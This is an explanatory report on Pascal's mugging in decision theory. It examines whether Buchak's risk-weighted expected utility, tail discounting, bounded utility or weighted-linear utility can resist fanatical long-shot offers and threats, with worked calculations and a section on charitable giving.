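# Risk-weighted expected utility and risk aversion as responses to Pascal's mugging

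## What is Pascal's mugging, and what does risk-weighted expected utility change?

Pascal's mugging is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks the agent for something small and promises an enormous reward in return, which will almost certainly never arrive. On the standard account of rational choice, it is rational to accept if the promised reward is large enough, however unlikely the stranger is to deliver it. This looks like a mistake to many people, and one natural explanation is that the standard account allows too little caution about risk. In the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule that allows more, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU).

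### The mugger's offer

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The best-known version of the story is *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of a wallet holding 10 livres. The mugger offers to come back tomorrow with ten times that amount, then with 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly refuses. He puts the chance of getting 100 livres back at perhaps one in 1,000, and the chance of getting 20,000 much lower, because he doubts that the man has that much money.

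So the mugger stops offering money and instead claims to have magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the man has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and the probability that he both has them and will keep whatever promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it, and Pascal hands it over because he can find no flaw in the arithmetic.

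The arithmetic is that of expected utility (EU). A utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Expected utility theory says that a rational agent prefers the option with the higher total of probability-weighted utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Pascal counts every happy day as one unit, so the offer is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 units, and he gives up 1 unit by accepting it. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to the dialogue, gives the general condition. Pascal pays whenever *p* × *u* is greater than 1, where *p* is the probability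 he gives to the mugger delivering and *u* is the number of happy days promised. Whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger only has to promise more than 1/*p* days.

This depends on Pascal's utility having no upper limit, so that a big enough promise always exists, and on his having agreed to a single probability for every promise, "however extravagantly generous". If his confidence shrank at least as fast as the promise grew, as it seems to when the mugger is offering livres, the product of the two might never reach 1. The mugger insists that his powers are strictly finite, so the case doesn't involve infinity, unlike Pascal's own wager about eternal life.

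Russell's characters consider whether Pascal could refuse because nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well. Allowing for error changes how large the mugger's promise must be, but some promise is still large enough. Suppose that muggers come in two equally common kinds, one honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and the other with probability 10⁻²⁰, and that Pascal cannot tell them apart. When he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, he should act on about half that figure, the average of the two. He should then refuse an offer that looks like a 50 per cent profit. But the original offer looked like a hundredfold return, and half of that is still 50 times the value of the wallet. The correction can also make an offer more attractive. A mugger who strikes Pascal as especially dishonest has to promise more, and since Pascal's impression is worthless, the larger promise is a better bet than it looks.

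Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same claim recklessness. They prove that anyone who ranks options by expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept it. For any sure good *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is a good *y* worth more than 1/*p* times as much as *x*, so a chance *p* of getting *y* has a higher expected value than *x*. The converse holds too, so a maximiser of expected value can reject fanaticism if and only if they put a ceiling on how good a finite outcome can be.

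Maximising expected *utility* is slightly more flexible than maximising expected value. As Wilkinson notes, utility can be any increasing function of value, including one that flattens out towards a limit as value keeps rising. This flattening is the orthodox way of being averse to risk.

### Alice, Bob and the Allais choices

Bostrom's Pascal mentions that he does not believe in risk aversion, and the mugger answers that this makes things easier. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* uses two characters to show that people can be averse to risk for different reasons. Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 than a fair coin-flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing for a chance at $100.

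Only Alice's reason fits expected utility theory. An agent who maximises expected utility strictly prefers the sure $50 to the coin-flip only if the first $50 adds more utility than the second. Alice's utility function is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Bob's is linear, so under the theory he should be indifferent between the $50 and the coin-flip. An orthodox theorist can either attribute to Bob a concave utility function he does not have or call his preference irrational.

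Many decision theorists are constructivists, so this would not trouble them. They think an agent's utility function is constructed from her preferences, so there is no independent fact about Bob's desire for money that the curve could misrepresent. To persuade them, Buchak needs preferences that fit no utility curve, or only one with absurd consequences.

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that a utility function curved enough to explain ordinary caution over small sums implies absurd caution over large ones. Suppose that someone turns down a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, whatever her wealth. If she maximises expected utility and her utility function stays concave, she must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount of money, and few people have preferences like that.

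The preferences that no curve fits go back to the French economist Maurice Allais, who published them in 1953. Picture a lottery with 100 tickets, and four gambles on it:

| Gamble | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, since an 11 per cent chance of winning is hardly better than a 10 per cent chance and the prize in L1 is much bigger. Most also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 is a million for certain and L3 might leave them with nothing. No utilities fit both choices, because preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.1*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0) to be greater than 0.11*u*($1m), and preferring L4 to L3 requires the reverse.

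The table also shows that these people violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. Under this principle, a column in which two gambles have the same outcome should make no difference to the choice between them. L1 and L2 have the same outcome on the last 89 tickets, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, the two choices are identical. But the column matters a good deal to someone who cares about certainty, because it determines whether a guaranteed outcome is available.

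### The formula

Buchak's rule starts from a different way of calculating expected utility. In one of her examples, a trip to the beach has utility 2 if the day is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The usual sum is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. One can also start with the worst outcome and add each successive gain, weighted by the probability of getting it. The trip yields at least 2 for certain, 1 more with probability 0.8, and a further 3 with probability 0.4. This gives 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, which is also 4.

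In risk-weighted expected utility, a risk function *r* transforms the probability attached to each step of the climb. List the outcomes from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting outcome *i* or something better. Then:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function *r* rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With r(p) = p², the chance of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.64 and the chance of 0.4 a weight of 0.16, so the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. Regrouping the terms by outcome shows where the lost value went:

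| Weather | Utility | Probability | Weight when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Warm | 3 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Hot | 6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

A warm day and a hot day are equally likely, but the warm day gets three times as much weight as the hot day because an outcome's weight depends on its rank in the gamble as well as its probability.

A convex risk function such as r(p) = p² makes an agent risk-avoidant, meaning that worse outcomes get more weight than their probability. A concave function has the opposite effect, and with r(p) = √p the trip to the beach is worth about 4.79. If *r* is a straight line, r(p) = p, the formula becomes ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², Bob can keep his straight-line utility and still take the sure $50, because he values the coin-flip at $25. An agent can also combine Alice's concave *u* with Bob's convex *r*.

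Risk-weighted expected utility also accommodates the Allais preferences. If $0 has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, an agent with r(p) = p² has both preferences when the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. Someone whose utility is linear in money assigns $5 million a utility of 5, so with r(p) = p² she would choose L3 over L4. She would have the Allais preferences with a more risk-averse function, such as r(p) = p³.

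Buchak's book uses a functional form that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility". Kenny Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes the two theories as formally identical, but Quiggin's as descriptive and Buchak's as normative. Buchak also notes that Quiggin took the probabilities as given, while in her version they are the agent's own degrees of belief. Rachael Briggs (2015), in a review also titled *Risk and Rationality*, likewise presents Buchak's theory as a rival account of ideal rationality. Economists had long known that people choose in roughly this way, and Buchak claims that they may be rational to do so.

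### Why proportion might not matter

The argument for that claim starts from the idea that decision theory is about taking means to ends. An agent has to judge how much she values various ends, represented by *u*, and how likely each act is to realise them, represented by *p*. Buchak argues that these two judgments do not settle what to do. Two people could value every sum of money alike and agree on every probability, yet one might think a small chance of a fortune the better means to their shared aim, while the other preferred a high chance of a moderate sum. Maximising expected utility is one way to decide, which is to always choose the act with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Buchak thinks rationality allows different answers here, just as it allows people to have different desires.

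If one act can turn out better than another and cannot turn out worse, it is the better means. So improving any possible outcome must raise an act's value, though not necessarily in proportion to the outcome's probability. In the formula, this means that *r* must be strictly increasing. Easwaran finds the condition easier to see in the marginal weights, shown in the last column of the beach table, which must all be above zero. If the hot day had weight zero, making it more pleasant would not improve the trip at all. The condition therefore rules out maximin, which considers only the worst outcome. It also requires giving some weight to a mugger's promise, and Beckstead and Thomas conclude that Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism only if utility is bounded.

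The argument makes a good case that the idea of a means to an end does not by itself require proportional weighting. There might still be a separate argument for proportional weighting, as Buchak allows. Some theorists have argued that maximisers of expected utility do better in the long run, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such arguments have fallen somewhat out of favour. Others appeal to the axioms, and then the dispute is largely about the sure-thing principle, which people with the Allais preferences reject.

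### Pettigrew's objection

Richard Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that none of this calls for a new theory, because orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can if outcomes are described in more detail. For example, leaving with nothing after turning down a certain million is arguably a worse outcome than leaving with nothing when that was always likely. Once these outcomes have different utilities, the Allais preferences no longer contradict expected utility theory.

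Pettigrew does this systematically. He pairs each outcome with the act that produced it. To get the pair's new utility, he multiplies the old utility by the outcome's weight in Buchak's formula and divides by the outcome's probability. For the beach trip, the new utilities are 3.6 for cold, 3.6 for warm and 2.4 for hot. Their ordinary expected utility is 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 3.12, the same as the trip's risk-weighted expected utility.

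In her 2013 book, Buchak doubted that any such scheme could be consistent, because outcomes with equal utility can be placed in either order and their weights change with the order. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she grants that Pettigrew solved this by lumping tied outcomes together, but she still objects to what the new numbers mean. In the beach trip example, the hot day now scores lowest, although the agent would choose a hot day over a cold one. Subtracting 2 from each of the original utilities gives 0, 1 and 4. This only changes the scale, like converting from one temperature scale to another, so preferences between acts stay the same. But the new utilities become 0, 1.2 and 1.6, and the hot day scores highest. The same preferences between acts thus go with opposite rankings of the redescribed outcomes. Buchak argues that Pettigrew has forced two distinct attitudes, desire for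 outcomes and attitude to risk, into one number.

That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the new utilities measure what the agent wants. It is less serious for a theorist who uses utilities only to represent the agent's choices, though Buchak replies that even then the new utilities match no recognisable feature of the agent's preferences. The dispute matters little for Pascal's mugging, because Pettigrew's redescribed agent and Buchak's original one make the same choices, including whether to pay the mugger.

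Pettigrew has another argument with a stronger conclusion, that an agent who departs from expected utility values her options badly. In Buchak's example, a bet on heads in a fair coin toss pays 100 or 0, a bet on tails pays the reverse, and not betting pays 50. An expected utility maximiser values all three options at 50, while an agent with r(p) = p² values the bets at 25 each. The squared differences between these values and what the options turn out to be worth total 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second, however the coin lands. Buchak answers that the value of an act rates it as a means to the agent's ends and is not a forecast of its result. To someone who gives more weight to bad outcomes, an error about a bad outcome matters more than an equal error about a good one, so weighting the errors equally assumes the risk neutrality that is in dispute. She does concede that a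 risk-weighted agent cannot be described as trying to estimate, in the ordinary sense of accuracy, what her options are worth.

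## Does weighting for risk stop the mugger?

Risk weighting raises the payoff the mugger must promise, but a large enough finite promise will still persuade Pascal to pay. Suppose being left with nothing has utility 0, keeping the wallet has utility 1, and the mugger will deliver utility *U* with probability *p*. Buchak's formula weights the gain by r(p) instead of *p*, so paying is worth r(p) × *U*. Pascal pays whenever *U* is greater than 1/r(p).

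| Risk function | *U* must exceed, if p = 10⁻¹⁰ | *U* must exceed, if p = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| r(p) = p² | 10²⁰ | 10³² |
| r(p) = p³ | 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁸ |

With r(p) = p², Bostrom's Pascal would value a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days at only 10⁻¹⁴ of a happy day, so he would keep his wallet. But he has agreed to the same probability for every promise, so the mugger only has to come back and offer 10³³ days.

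No other risk function stops the mugger. Because *r* is strictly increasing from r(0) = 0, r(p) is positive whenever *p* is, so r(p) × *U* exceeds 1 when *U* is large enough. Only bounded utility would prevent this, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that Buchak's agent could not explain such a bound by her caution, because *r* already represents her caution. The bound would more naturally mean that good things eventually stop adding value.

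### The devil's 50,000 trades

A story that Beckstead and Thomas call Devil at Your Deathbed shows how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies shortly afterwards.

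An agent with r(p) = p² who values years linearly makes every one of these swaps. Each swap multiplies the value of her ticket by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, compared with 9.99 for an expected utility maximiser, so her risk aversion hardly matters. With r(p) = pᵏ, she would refuse only if *k* were above about 2,301. At that level of risk aversion, she would also prefer one sure year to a coin flip between nothing and 10⁶⁹² years, and she would still accept the swaps if the devil multiplied the prize by 100 each time instead of 10.

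Beckstead and Thomas use the story to show that every theory must be fanatical, timid or non-transitive. Timidity is the view that, for some payoff and probability, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in the probability. If an agent is never timid, the devil can always find a swap that improves her ticket. If her ranking is also transitive, meaning that it ranks A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C, then it ranks some minute chance of a vast payoff above the sure year, which is fanaticism. Most of the debate over this trilemma is about fanaticism and timidity.

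Beckstead and Thomas have an argument against timidity that involves no large losses. Imagine a mechanism with a 10 per cent chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. Engineers redesign it to save 10,000, but 1 per cent of the time it partly fails and saves 999. That looks like a clear improvement. They redesign it again, so that it saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 redesigns, it has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of lives, and it saves nobody if it fails. An agent who is timid about this case must deny that the final mechanism is better than the original, although no redesign reduced the number of lives saved by more than one.

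### What risk avoidance achieves

Risk weighting does help in some neighbouring cases. The calculations that follow apply Buchak's formula directly and do not come from the published literature.

One such case is the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ if that takes *n* flips. A prize of 2 has probability 1/2, a prize of 4 has probability 1/4, and so on, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected value and the total is infinite. Yet the player has a 75 per cent chance of winning no more than 4.

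For an agent with r(p) = p², the game is worth 3. She gets 2 for certain, a further 2 with probability 1/2, a further 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Squaring the probabilities gives 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ, she gets 4 for certain, a further 12 with probability 1/2, a further 48 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each further gain contributes 3, so the total is infinite again.

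The orthodox treatment of risk aversion, which uses a concave utility curve, met the same difficulty in the St. Petersburg game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramér gave the game a finite value in 1728 by supposing that the utility of money grows as its square root, and Daniel Bernoulli used a logarithm to similar effect in 1738. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the paradox back. A risk function delays the problem in much the same way as a concave utility curve that rises without limit.

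Risk weighting is more useful to someone who grows more sceptical as the promise grows. Suppose that Pascal's credence in a promise of *U* is U⁻ᵃ, where a larger *a* means that his confidence falls faster. With r(p) = pᵏ, the offer is worth U¹⁻ᵏᵃ to him. Its value therefore stops growing as *U* grows once *ka* reaches 1, whereas for a maximiser of expected utility *a* itself must reach 1.

If *a* is 1/2, for example, Pascal thinks the mugger has a one in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise of a million, and a one in a million chance of keeping a promise of a trillion. The expected utilities are 1,000 and 1,000,000, so an orthodox Pascal is more willing to hand over his wallet when the mugger promises more. With r(p) = p², both offers are worth 1, the same as the wallet. If his credence falls any faster as the promise grows, the larger promise is the worse offer.

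This is a real gain, because modest scepticism is easier to justify than severe scepticism. But Pascal's credence has to keep falling without end as the promised amount grows. If he gives even a tiny fixed probability to the mugger's being able to deliver any finite amount, his credence never falls below that probability, and the mugger can overcome any *k* by promising enough.

### Discounting the tails

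A more drastic remedy is a risk function that gives the smallest probabilities no weight. Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that Buchak's theory faces a dilemma here. If *r* gives some weight to every positive probability, high enough stakes will still dominate the calculation. If *r* gives some positive probabilities no weight, the agent will treat terrible gambles as safe. In an example Baker takes from Yoaav Isaacs, the agent would treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of winning a penny as if it were a sure penny.

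According to Baker, Buchak acknowledges in her book that the St Petersburg problem persists for an agent with unbounded utility, and she worries that "bounding the utility function seems ad hoc". Beckstead and Thomas report that she also mentions, without endorsing it, giving extreme outcomes zero weight. That would violate her condition that *r* be strictly increasing.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea with what they call tail discounting, which sets a probability threshold, say one in a million. An outcome is in the right tail of a gamble if the chance of doing at least that well is no higher than the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is no higher than the threshold. The agent compares gambles by the expected value of the outcomes in between and uses the tails only to break ties. In Buchak's terms, r(p) is infinitesimal below the threshold, meaning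 positive but smaller than every positive real number. No finite promise multiplied by an infinitesimal weight can reach 1, so Pascal refuses every offer whose probability is below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas note that this extreme form of risk weighting satisfies the most important of Buchak's axioms, including dominance.

However, discounting gives strange results near the threshold. Improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than improving one life with a probability just above it. Discounting also does nothing about long shots above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure good there is a larger good that is worth more at a probability of 0.000011. Infinitesimals also leave a question about dominance open, since Beckstead and Thomas do not know whether any reasonable version of discounting can respect all their dominance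 principles when St Petersburg gambles are possible.

Tail discounters can also lose money predictably. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes two boxes, Risky and Safe, with a 10 per cent chance that both are winners; otherwise both are losers. If they are winners, Safe contains $1,000 and Risky has an even chance of containing $1 million or nothing. If they are losers, Safe contains $10 and Risky $20. A tail discounter with an artificially high threshold of 5 per cent ignores the million, values Risky at $20 and Safe at $109, and will pay extra for Safe. When she learns whether the boxes are winners, she prefers Risky either way and pays again to swap for it, though she could have had it for free at the start.

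### A ceiling on utility

Economists and decision theorists more often stop the mugger by bounding utility. One of Baker's examples is the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays close to *x* for small amounts and levels off at 100. With this function, a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of anything the mugger promises is worth at most 10⁻⁸. In general, a ceiling protects a maximiser of expected utility if it is lower than 1/p, and a risk-weighted agent if it is lower than 1/r(p). At p = 10⁻¹⁰, an agent with r(p) = p² can therefore set her ceiling up to 10²⁰ instead of 10¹⁰. This may be the best use for risk weighting here, since a higher ceiling distorts fewer ordinary choices.

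The distortions appear wherever the stakes come close to the ceiling. Under Baker's function, a 49 per cent chance of 100,000 units of value is worse than a 51 per cent chance of 10,000, because both prizes have a utility very close to 100. Raising the ceiling only moves the problem to larger prizes.

Barrett gives a more troubling case. Suppose a world of 10¹⁰ happy lives is already very near the ceiling. An agent is almost certain that she lives in such a world, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that she is the only person in existence. She can choose an act that adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big, or one that adds a single life if she is alone. If the big world is close enough to the ceiling, she should choose the second act. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical, because the agent gives up an almost certain and enormous gain for a tiny chance of a tiny one.

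These examples are a stronger objection to a ceiling on moral value than to a ceiling on the value of what a person wants for himself. Pascal might reasonably think that after some vast number of happy days, more would add almost nothing. It is harder to argue that helping a stranger matters less because many other people are already doing well.

### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

Buchak's theory excludes maximin, but Easwaran shows that a rule close to it fits her formula if the weights can be infinite. One of his risk functions is −log(1 − p), which rises from 0 to infinity instead of stopping at 1. An agent who uses it first compares the worst outcomes of two gambles. If they are equally bad, she compares the rest of each gamble using finite weights. Improving any outcome still improves the gamble, so she respects stochastic dominance. This means she prefers one gamble to another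 if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some level. Easwaran's rule gives up only two of Buchak's axioms, both of which exist to prevent infinite weights.

A Pascal with this risk function never trades his wallet for a promise that might fail, but only if he is sure of keeping the wallet. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that he will lose it anyway before he can spend anything. Both options might now leave him with nothing, so he compares the finite parts. Keeping the wallet is worth −log(0.1), or about 2.3, and a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of *U* is worth about 10⁻¹⁰ × *U*. He therefore pays once the promise exceeds about 2.3 × 10¹⁰, so he is only slightly harder to rob than a maximiser of expected utility.

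This Pascal also refuses the devil's first swap, however large the prize, but he would have made all the later swaps if he had started with the 99.9 per cent ticket. He is timid only about giving up a certainty. Since hardly anything is certain, the rule offers little protection in practice, and a mugger could exploit it by threatening him with something worse than losing his money.

### Weights that depend on the prize

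Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, reject Buchak's theory because it violates an axiom called Betweenness, under which anyone who is indifferent between two options should value a lottery between them the same as either one. An agent with r(p) = p² values a coin flip between 0 and 100 the same as a sure 25. If a second coin decides which of these she gets, she values the combination at only 18.75. Bottomley and Williamson also object that both expected and risk-weighted expected utility require the same attitude to risk whether the stakes are loose change or millions of dollars.

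Their alternative is weighted-linear utility, in which an outcome's weight *w* depends on how good it is and not on its rank in the gamble. The standard formula is:

WLU = (p₁w₁u₁ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ)

How this rule handles the mugger depends on the weights. The following calculation is this report's own. If getting nothing has a weight of 1, the mugger's offer is worth roughly *p* × *w*(*U*) × *U* when *p* is tiny. This value keeps growing with *U* unless the weights fall at least as fast as 1/*U*. The weights also cannot fall much faster than that, because a better prize would then make the gamble worse.

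One function that meets both conditions is w(U) = c/(c + U), where *c* is a constant. The offer is then never worth more than cp/(1 − p). If *c* is a million and *p* is 10⁻¹⁰, this limit is about a ten-thousandth of the wallet's value, so Pascal refuses the offer however much the mugger promises.

An agent with these weights accepts nine of the devil's swaps and refuses the tenth. She then has a 99.1 per cent chance of a billion years, and no prize would be large enough to make her accept the next ticket's 99.0 per cent chance. She would also choose a million years for certain over a coin flip between nothing and any finite prize. Weighted-linear utility can therefore stop the mugger while respecting Betweenness, but like bounded utility it does so by being timid.

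### Whether to accept fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that the mugger's argument has merit. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making a vast number of blissful lives possible. Most people would choose to prevent the death, but Wilkinson thinks this intuition should carry little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

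Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Someone who rejects it must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's, and must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their present choices must also depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

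In Barrett's example of how such events matter, an agent prefers saving one life for certain to a 20 per cent chance of saving 1,000. (A realistic case would use a much smaller probability.) Barrett then adds lives that exist whatever the agent does. There are none if the gamble would pay off, and otherwise one, two, three or four, each with probability 20 per cent. The gamble now leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000 lives with equal probability, and the sure option to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The gamble is better by stochastic dominance, which Buchak's theory respects. If lives that the agent cannot affect should make no difference, the gamble must also be better without them.

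Barrett answers that the two principles in this argument conflict even for fanatics, as Russell has proved. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. One gamble pays 2 if it lands left and a St Petersburg prize of 4, 8, 16 and so on if it lands right, and a second gamble does the reverse. They offer the same chances of the same prizes, so by stochastic dominance they are equally good. But now suppose the first gamble is also added to each option as a background that the choice does not affect. Two copies of the first gamble pay 4, 8, 16 and so on, while one of each gamble pays 6, 10, 18 and so on with the same probabilities, so the mixed pair is better. Fanatics therefore cannot use the conflict as an objection to their opponents' view.

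Fanaticism has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatic will value some gamble above each of its possible results, as the agent with r(p) = p² does when the St Petersburg prizes are 4ⁿ. With a few further assumptions, a fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. A risk-weighted agent with unbounded utility has these problems and also violates the sure-thing principle, so she lacks the consistency that makes expected utility theory attractive to many fanatics.

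Barrett thinks moderates should discount tiny probabilities but leave the threshold vague. The devil's argument then resembles the puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet some men are bald. Similarly, no single swap seems to make a significant probability negligible. A vague threshold is a good answer to the complaint that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but it does not remove the timidity, since somewhere in the vague region a slight loss of probability still outweighs any gain.

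The version Barrett favours discounts tiny probabilities of *making* an enormous difference, rather than tiny probabilities of an enormously good outcome. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a vast and happy future whatever the donor does, and that funding research would raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁸. An ordinary tail discounter would fund the research, because the total chance of that future is above any plausible threshold. Barrett's donor considers only the 10⁻¹⁸ that her money would add, so she gives to the malaria charity instead. This rule sometimes requires her to violate stochastic dominance. In the example with the background lives, she still saves the one life for certain, although the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching every total.

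## What does risk aversion say about threats and charitable long shots?

Suppose the mugger threatens Pascal instead of tempting him. If Pascal hands over his wallet, he loses 1 unit of utility and the danger ends. If he refuses, the mugger will, with probability *q*, use his powers to inflict a loss of *L*. If Pascal maximises expected utility, he compares a sure loss of 1 with an expected loss of *q* × *L*, so he hands over the wallet when *L* is greater than 1/*q*.

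A risk-avoidant Pascal gives in to smaller threats than an expected-utility maximiser does. If he refuses, his worst outcome is −*L*, and with probability 1 − *q* he ends up *L* better off than that. In Buchak's formula, refusing is therefore worth −*L* + r(1 − *q*) × *L*, which gives the loss a weight of 1 − r(1 − *q*). With r(p) = p², this weight is 2*q* − *q*², or about 2*q* when *q* is tiny. Pascal therefore pays once *L* exceeds about 1/(2*q*), half the threshold for an expected-utility maximiser.

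| Risk function | Promise must exceed, at probability 10⁻¹⁶ | Threat must exceed, at probability 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| r(p) = p² | 10³² | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| r(p) = p³ | 10⁴⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The same is true of every convex risk function, because its curve from 0 to 1 never rises above the straight line between its ends. So r(1 − q) is at most 1 − q, which leaves a weight of at least *q* for the worst outcome. A risk-avoidant agent can give almost no weight to a small chance of the best outcome, but she always weights a small chance of the worst outcome by at least its full probability.

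Risk weighting also stops helping the other defences when the mugger makes threats. With r(p) = p², Pascal could raise the ceiling on his utility and still ignore every promise. But to ignore every threat at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, he needs a floor at about −5 × 10⁹, which is tighter than the −10¹⁰ an expected utility maximiser would need. If he relies on growing sceptical as the stakes rise, his credence in a threat has to fall as fast as 1/*L*, just as it would without the risk function. So a mugger whose offer of 10¹⁸ happy days has failed should threaten 10¹⁸ equally bad ones. Pascal would give up almost 200 days to escape the threat, although the offer was worth next to nothing to him.

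### Insurance and lottery tickets

Some charitable long shots aim to prevent a disaster and others to bring about a triumph. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, compares both with a safer choice, the steady increase programme. Such a programme reliably does a little good, as the Against Malaria Foundation does by providing bed nets. Existential insurance, such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons or advocacy for pandemic precautions, makes a rare catastrophe less likely. An existential lottery ticket makes a rare triumph, such as the colonisation of Mars, more likely.

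In Buchak's example, each of the three programmes raises expected utility by 1, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them. The catastrophe has utility −100, the ordinary outcome 0 and the triumph 100. Insurance moves one percentage point of probability from the catastrophe to the ordinary outcome. The lottery ticket moves one point from the ordinary outcome to the triumph. The steady programme adds slightly more than 1 unit to the ordinary outcome. A strictly risk-avoidant donor ranks insurance first and the lottery ticket last, and a strictly risk-inclined donor (one with a concave risk function) ranks them in the reverse order.

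A simple case, not one of hers, shows how large the differences are. Let the chance of catastrophe be 0.01, the chance of triumph be zero, and r(p) = p². Before any donation, the world is worth −100 + 0.99² × 100 = −1.99.

| Programme | What it changes | Gain in EU | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | Removes the 0.01 chance of −100 | 1 | 1.99 |
| Steady increase | Raises the ordinary outcome from 0 to 1.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
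| Existential lottery ticket | Adds a 0.01 chance of 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The triumph would have to be 199 times as good for the ticket to match the insurance. The gap widens as the events become rarer. If the probabilities are one in a million and the stakes are a million, the insurance is still worth about 2 and the ticket is worth a millionth. A risk-avoidant agent therefore rejects long shots at a triumph and favours long shots that prevent a catastrophe, even when the probabilities and stakes are the same.

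Buchak notes an exception for extremely risk-avoidant donors. Insurance usually leaves some chance of the catastrophe, so a donor who cares almost only about the worst case would rather improve every outcome slightly, including that one. But her risk aversion would have to be very extreme. If the insurance cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.01, and the alternative adds exactly 1 unit to every outcome, a donor with r(p) = pᵏ prefers the alternative only when *k* is above about 457.

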